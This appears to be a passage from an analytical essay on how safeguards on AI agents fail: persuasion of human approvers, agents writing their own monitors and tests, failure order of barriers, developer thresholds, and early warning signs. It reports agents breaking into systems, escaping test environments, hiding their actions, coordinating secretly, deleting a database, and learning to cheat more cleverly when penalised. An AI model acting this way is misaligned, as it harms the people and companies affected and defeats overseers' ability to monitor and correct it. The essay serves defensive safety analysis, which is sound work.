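An agent that can't break through a barrier may be able to talk someone into opening it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. In the first experiments, participants discussed a British policy question by text and rated their agreement before and after. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. After about eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

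In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The donation experiment hardly tests this. Participants could lose at most a pound they had just received, and many people don't regard giving to a children's charity as acting against their interests. An experiment in which people risked their savings or jobs would be a much better test, though harder to run ethically.

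Even if the prediction is right, it offers an approver little protection. People approve an agent's requests because they want the task finished, and they don't usually think they are acting against their own interests. To get a harmful step approved, the agent only has to make it look routine.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections, but it helps little when an AI persuades someone to approve a deletion, because the deletion takes effect immediately.

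Hackenburg and colleagues' most useful result for designers is that the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when held to similar lengths and speeds. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A company could therefore make agents submit approval requests on a short form, with no room for a long argument. However, participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so the form should take its facts from the company's own records, as the refund checker does.

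An AI reviewer can be persuaded too. Exame describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference or said how many records the comparison covered, and other studies have found cases where reading the reasoning helps. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had a similar experience when it used AI to help analyse the Hugging Face attack. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found the AI's analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

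None of this measures how often an AI could talk a careful engineer into approving a dangerous action. Hackenburg and colleagues studied strangers in online surveys, who had little at stake and no professional duty to say no. It would be reasonable to treat the threshold at which careful human approval stops being reliable as close but unmeasured.

### Agents that maintain their own safeguards

Unlike the other capabilities, the last one can be used only if a company assigns the agent to write a monitor's rules or a checker's tests. As models get better at programming, companies will lose more by not assigning them this work.

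Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes how safeguards could weaken even if every part works as intended. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI applied hazard-analysis methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a generic AI developer. When an agent submits code for review, it also explains what the code does, and the reviewer tends to accept that explanation, which makes the review less independent. Over months, the agent's code and tests accumulate. Later agents learn from them, and reviewers use them to judge what looks normal. If the agents consistently miss some kind of flaw, the tests will eventually fail to catch it too.

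This could affect every safeguard that the agents help to maintain, and with such a common cause of failure, multiplying the safeguards' separate failure probabilities would be misleading. It can happen without bad intent. A company that bought three separate checkers would have much less protection than it expected if the same agent had written the tests for all three.

The available figures measure how much work agents do, so they are only indirect evidence about the quality of safeguards. Inc. Russia summarises a letter that AISI's leaders sent to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026. The share of Anthropic's research tasks in which Claude did most of the work rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The letter warns that if AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors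 missed at that stage could affect later models.

The simplest response is to decide which files no agent may edit and enforce that with separate credentials. A company can do this for a checker with 45 rules but would struggle to do it for an entire research codebase.

### An order of failure

Software barriers on shared networks will probably fail first as capabilities grow, followed by human approval, with hard-wired limits failing last.

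A model can attack a software barrier using skills that developers deliberately train, because finding and exploiting a flaw mostly involves reading and writing code. Attempts also take little time or money. Models have already got past such barriers outside simulations, most seriously in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Persuading a careful approver is slower. Each attempt takes up someone's time, and a strange request may make that person suspicious. A company can also add a second approver who knows the system. The order above applies to rare, irreversible actions that a competent person examines properly. Approval of routine requests was never reliable enough to have a threshold. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, but they were mostly inattentive and nobody had to persuade them, so this result doesn't show that careful approval has failed.

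Hard-wired limits are, almost by definition, the last safeguards to fail. For example, text and commands can't move a steel stop at the end of a rail. A model that doesn't control a robot would have to get a person to remove the stop, so human judgment would have to fail first.

This order is much less certain than the one inside a nuclear weapon, which rests on stable physical properties. It depends on a forecast of how quickly different skills will improve, and one surprising model could prove that forecast wrong. A company could still make some use of the order by having any breach of the software barrier automatically disconnect the machinery. The least reliable layer would then serve as an alarm for the others. The alarm would fail if a model got through unnoticed, so it would need a detector that the model couldn't reach.

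An office agent is an example of where the order fails. Suppose the agent reads a manager's email, drafts replies and prepares payments. Software limits which systems it can reach, the manager approves every payment, and the bank caps transfers at $20,000 a day.

This agent's ordinary job is to write to the person who approves its requests, so it could get a bad payment approved without breaking into anything. Human approval might well fail before the software barrier does. The bank's cap should last longest because it runs on another organisation's computers. But the cap isn't hard-wired. A customer can ask the bank to raise it, so this final barrier also depends on the judgment of a person, someone at the bank who has never dealt with the agent. For office work, a company should set the cap at a loss it can afford and make it hard to change by email.

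The order fits the detector at the Advanced Photon Source better. If its agent somehow became a determined opponent, the first layer at risk would be the gateway between the agent and the control system, followed by the operator who confirms large moves and then the travel limit.

How much protection the motor's travel limit provides depends on how it is implemented. If the limit is set in firmware that staff can update over the network, a model that gets past the gateway might be able to change it too, so it should be counted as a software barrier. A separately wired switch that cuts the motor's power would be a last barrier independent of that software. Neither would stop the agent from ruining an experiment within the permitted range or inventing its results.

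### Where developers draw the line

AI developers publish their own thresholds, mostly to guide decisions about training and releasing models. These thresholds are less useful for judging whether a particular safeguard still works.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces the wording of OpenAI's framework as it stood in January 2026. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. OpenAI adds that models able to bypass safeguards "such as sandboxing or monitoring services" could compromise its ability to deal with all other risks. This is close to a capability threshold for a safeguard, but OpenAI gives it as a reason for concern rather than a requirement, so a model can count as High without showing that it can bypass a sandbox.

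The "Critical" level above it covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at this level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* had reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as models approached or crossed its thresholds.

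Anthropic has moved away from sharp thresholds. Its earlier policy was a set of if-then commitments that required stricter protections if a model crossed a threshold. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) explains that version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to halt training automatically if adequate protections weren't ready. One reason was that models had come close to critical levels and Anthropic couldn't determine whether they had crossed them. In biology, for example, its tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one.

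Under its revised policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi interprets the policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, based on flexibility and the requirement to make a strong argument.

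Anthropic's August Risk Report is closer to what an operator needs because it treats capability and inclination separately. It makes separate arguments that Anthropic's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", that they are unlikely to be severely misaligned, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if they were. If one of these claims fails, readers can see which others still support the conclusion. The report also revises Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. This threshold matters for the sixth capability because a model that can automate research can presumably also write the safeguards around it.

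Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, ties its thresholds to oversight more directly. At the first level, a model is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that, without further safeguards, the company couldn't rule out a serious loss of human control. At the second, the company couldn't rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. This is the most useful of the three approaches for a company that relies on a monitor, because it identifies which safeguard stops being enough. The company would still have to work out how to measure these levels.

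OpenAI has since moved in a similar direction. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company has proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the first threshold to prioritise monitorability, or how easily a monitor can catch a system's misbehaviour.

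The online shop could not use any of these definitions to check whether its refund cap still works. For other customers, though, a Critical label for cybersecurity is a good reason to stop treating a software barrier on a shared network as the main protection.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Premise 4 is that people can recognise in time when deployments stop being tool-like or models stop respecting their constraints. The July 2026 attack counts against it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking into systems for two months before they reached Hugging Face, without anyone realising what they were doing. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level more than a month after disclosing the attack, and that model wasn't the one chiefly responsible. So the sandbox failed, harming a real company, before any model carried the label that should have warned of such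 an event.

An early sign was an outage that the agents' activity caused in an internal service. OpenAI investigated and locked the service down without understanding the scale of the problem, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Staff in Chicago similarly fixed only the symptom when fuses blew on the Therac-20. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later found that the agents had coordinated for days on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI accepts that early signs could have prompted a faster response.

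The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had also given a public warning in May 2026, in a report documenting 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped test environments, and some had tried to hide what they had done. Before the July attack, companies therefore had plenty of evidence about what agents might do, but they were much less prepared to act on it.

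Defenders of gradual deployment can point to OpenAI's long-running model, which the company first released to a limited group of its own staff. OpenAI writes that their use revealed kinds of failure its evaluations had missed, and concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The company could pause access while the failures were still minor, then turn them into new evaluations.

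Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives a similar example from a simpler system, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. It behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. In both cases, the tests were shorter than the real use. If people adopt AI slowly for the most consequential uses, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there should also be time to learn from failures elsewhere.

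A limited release can also reveal rare misbehaviour that an evaluation would probably miss, because it includes far more runs. Suppose a new model misbehaves seriously once in 100,000 runs. An evaluation of 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of including at least one case, while a limited release of 300,000 runs has about a 95% chance. If the monitor recognises only half of the cases, it still has a 78% chance of catching at least one during the release. This is a strong argument for gradual release, provided that the first case causes little damage and someone can step in before the next one.

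An agent can act too fast for that condition to hold. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but its reviews arrive about 30 minutes late. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. A review that late can protect the next project, but the first one has to rely on backups.

The opposing view is that warnings may become rarer while the danger grows. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If so, each time a developer trains away visible misconduct, any that remains could be harder to see. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the AI did not want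 to take over or see humans as obstacles. On this view, a clumsy failure like that one may be among the last clear warnings.

Anthropic's Risk Report acknowledges that "capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". A sudden change would leave less time between the first small failure and a large one. AISI's forecasting record is also slightly discouraging. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) warned that oversight could degrade as models improved. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

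A falling number of alerts can mean that there are fewer cases or that the monitor is catching a smaller share of them. Suppose a monitor raises 100 genuine alerts in one month and 20 a few months later. If it caught half of all cases in both months, the number of cases fell from 200 to 40. But if there were 200 cases in both months, its catch rate fell from 50% to 10%. The first would be excellent news and the second would be a crisis, but we can't tell which happened from the alert count alone.

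A company can get some idea of whether a fall in alerts reflects a real improvement by planting known violations in the records that the monitor reviews, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands to test human approvers. If the monitor keeps catching planted cases at the same rate while other alerts fall, the improvement is probably real. This works less well for a new model, because people would base the planted cases on misconduct they already know about. Outside investigators could help by looking for kinds of misconduct that the company hasn't thought of.

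Noticing a problem also achieves little unless someone acts on it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. OpenAI did act after July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards, and The Free Press Journal reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. This shows that a warning can change a developer's plans, at least after an embarrassing public incident.

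Premise 4 is therefore more convincing for some capabilities than for others. Persistence tends to produce many failed attempts, which software can count. Attacks on software barriers often leave traces, though people can misread them for months, as became clear in July. Hidden reasoning and the ability to recognise tests are much harder to detect, because both weaken the tools that would show a threshold had been crossed. A company should set up its caps and hard-wired limits before it sees a warning about either.

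Customers may have an advantage over developers here. AISI's letter notes that AI companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. The developer will then usually encounter a dangerous capability before its customers do, and they can prepare if the developer recognises the problem and tells them. The letter also warns that governments and independent researchers may learn about the models' real capabilities only after a long delay.
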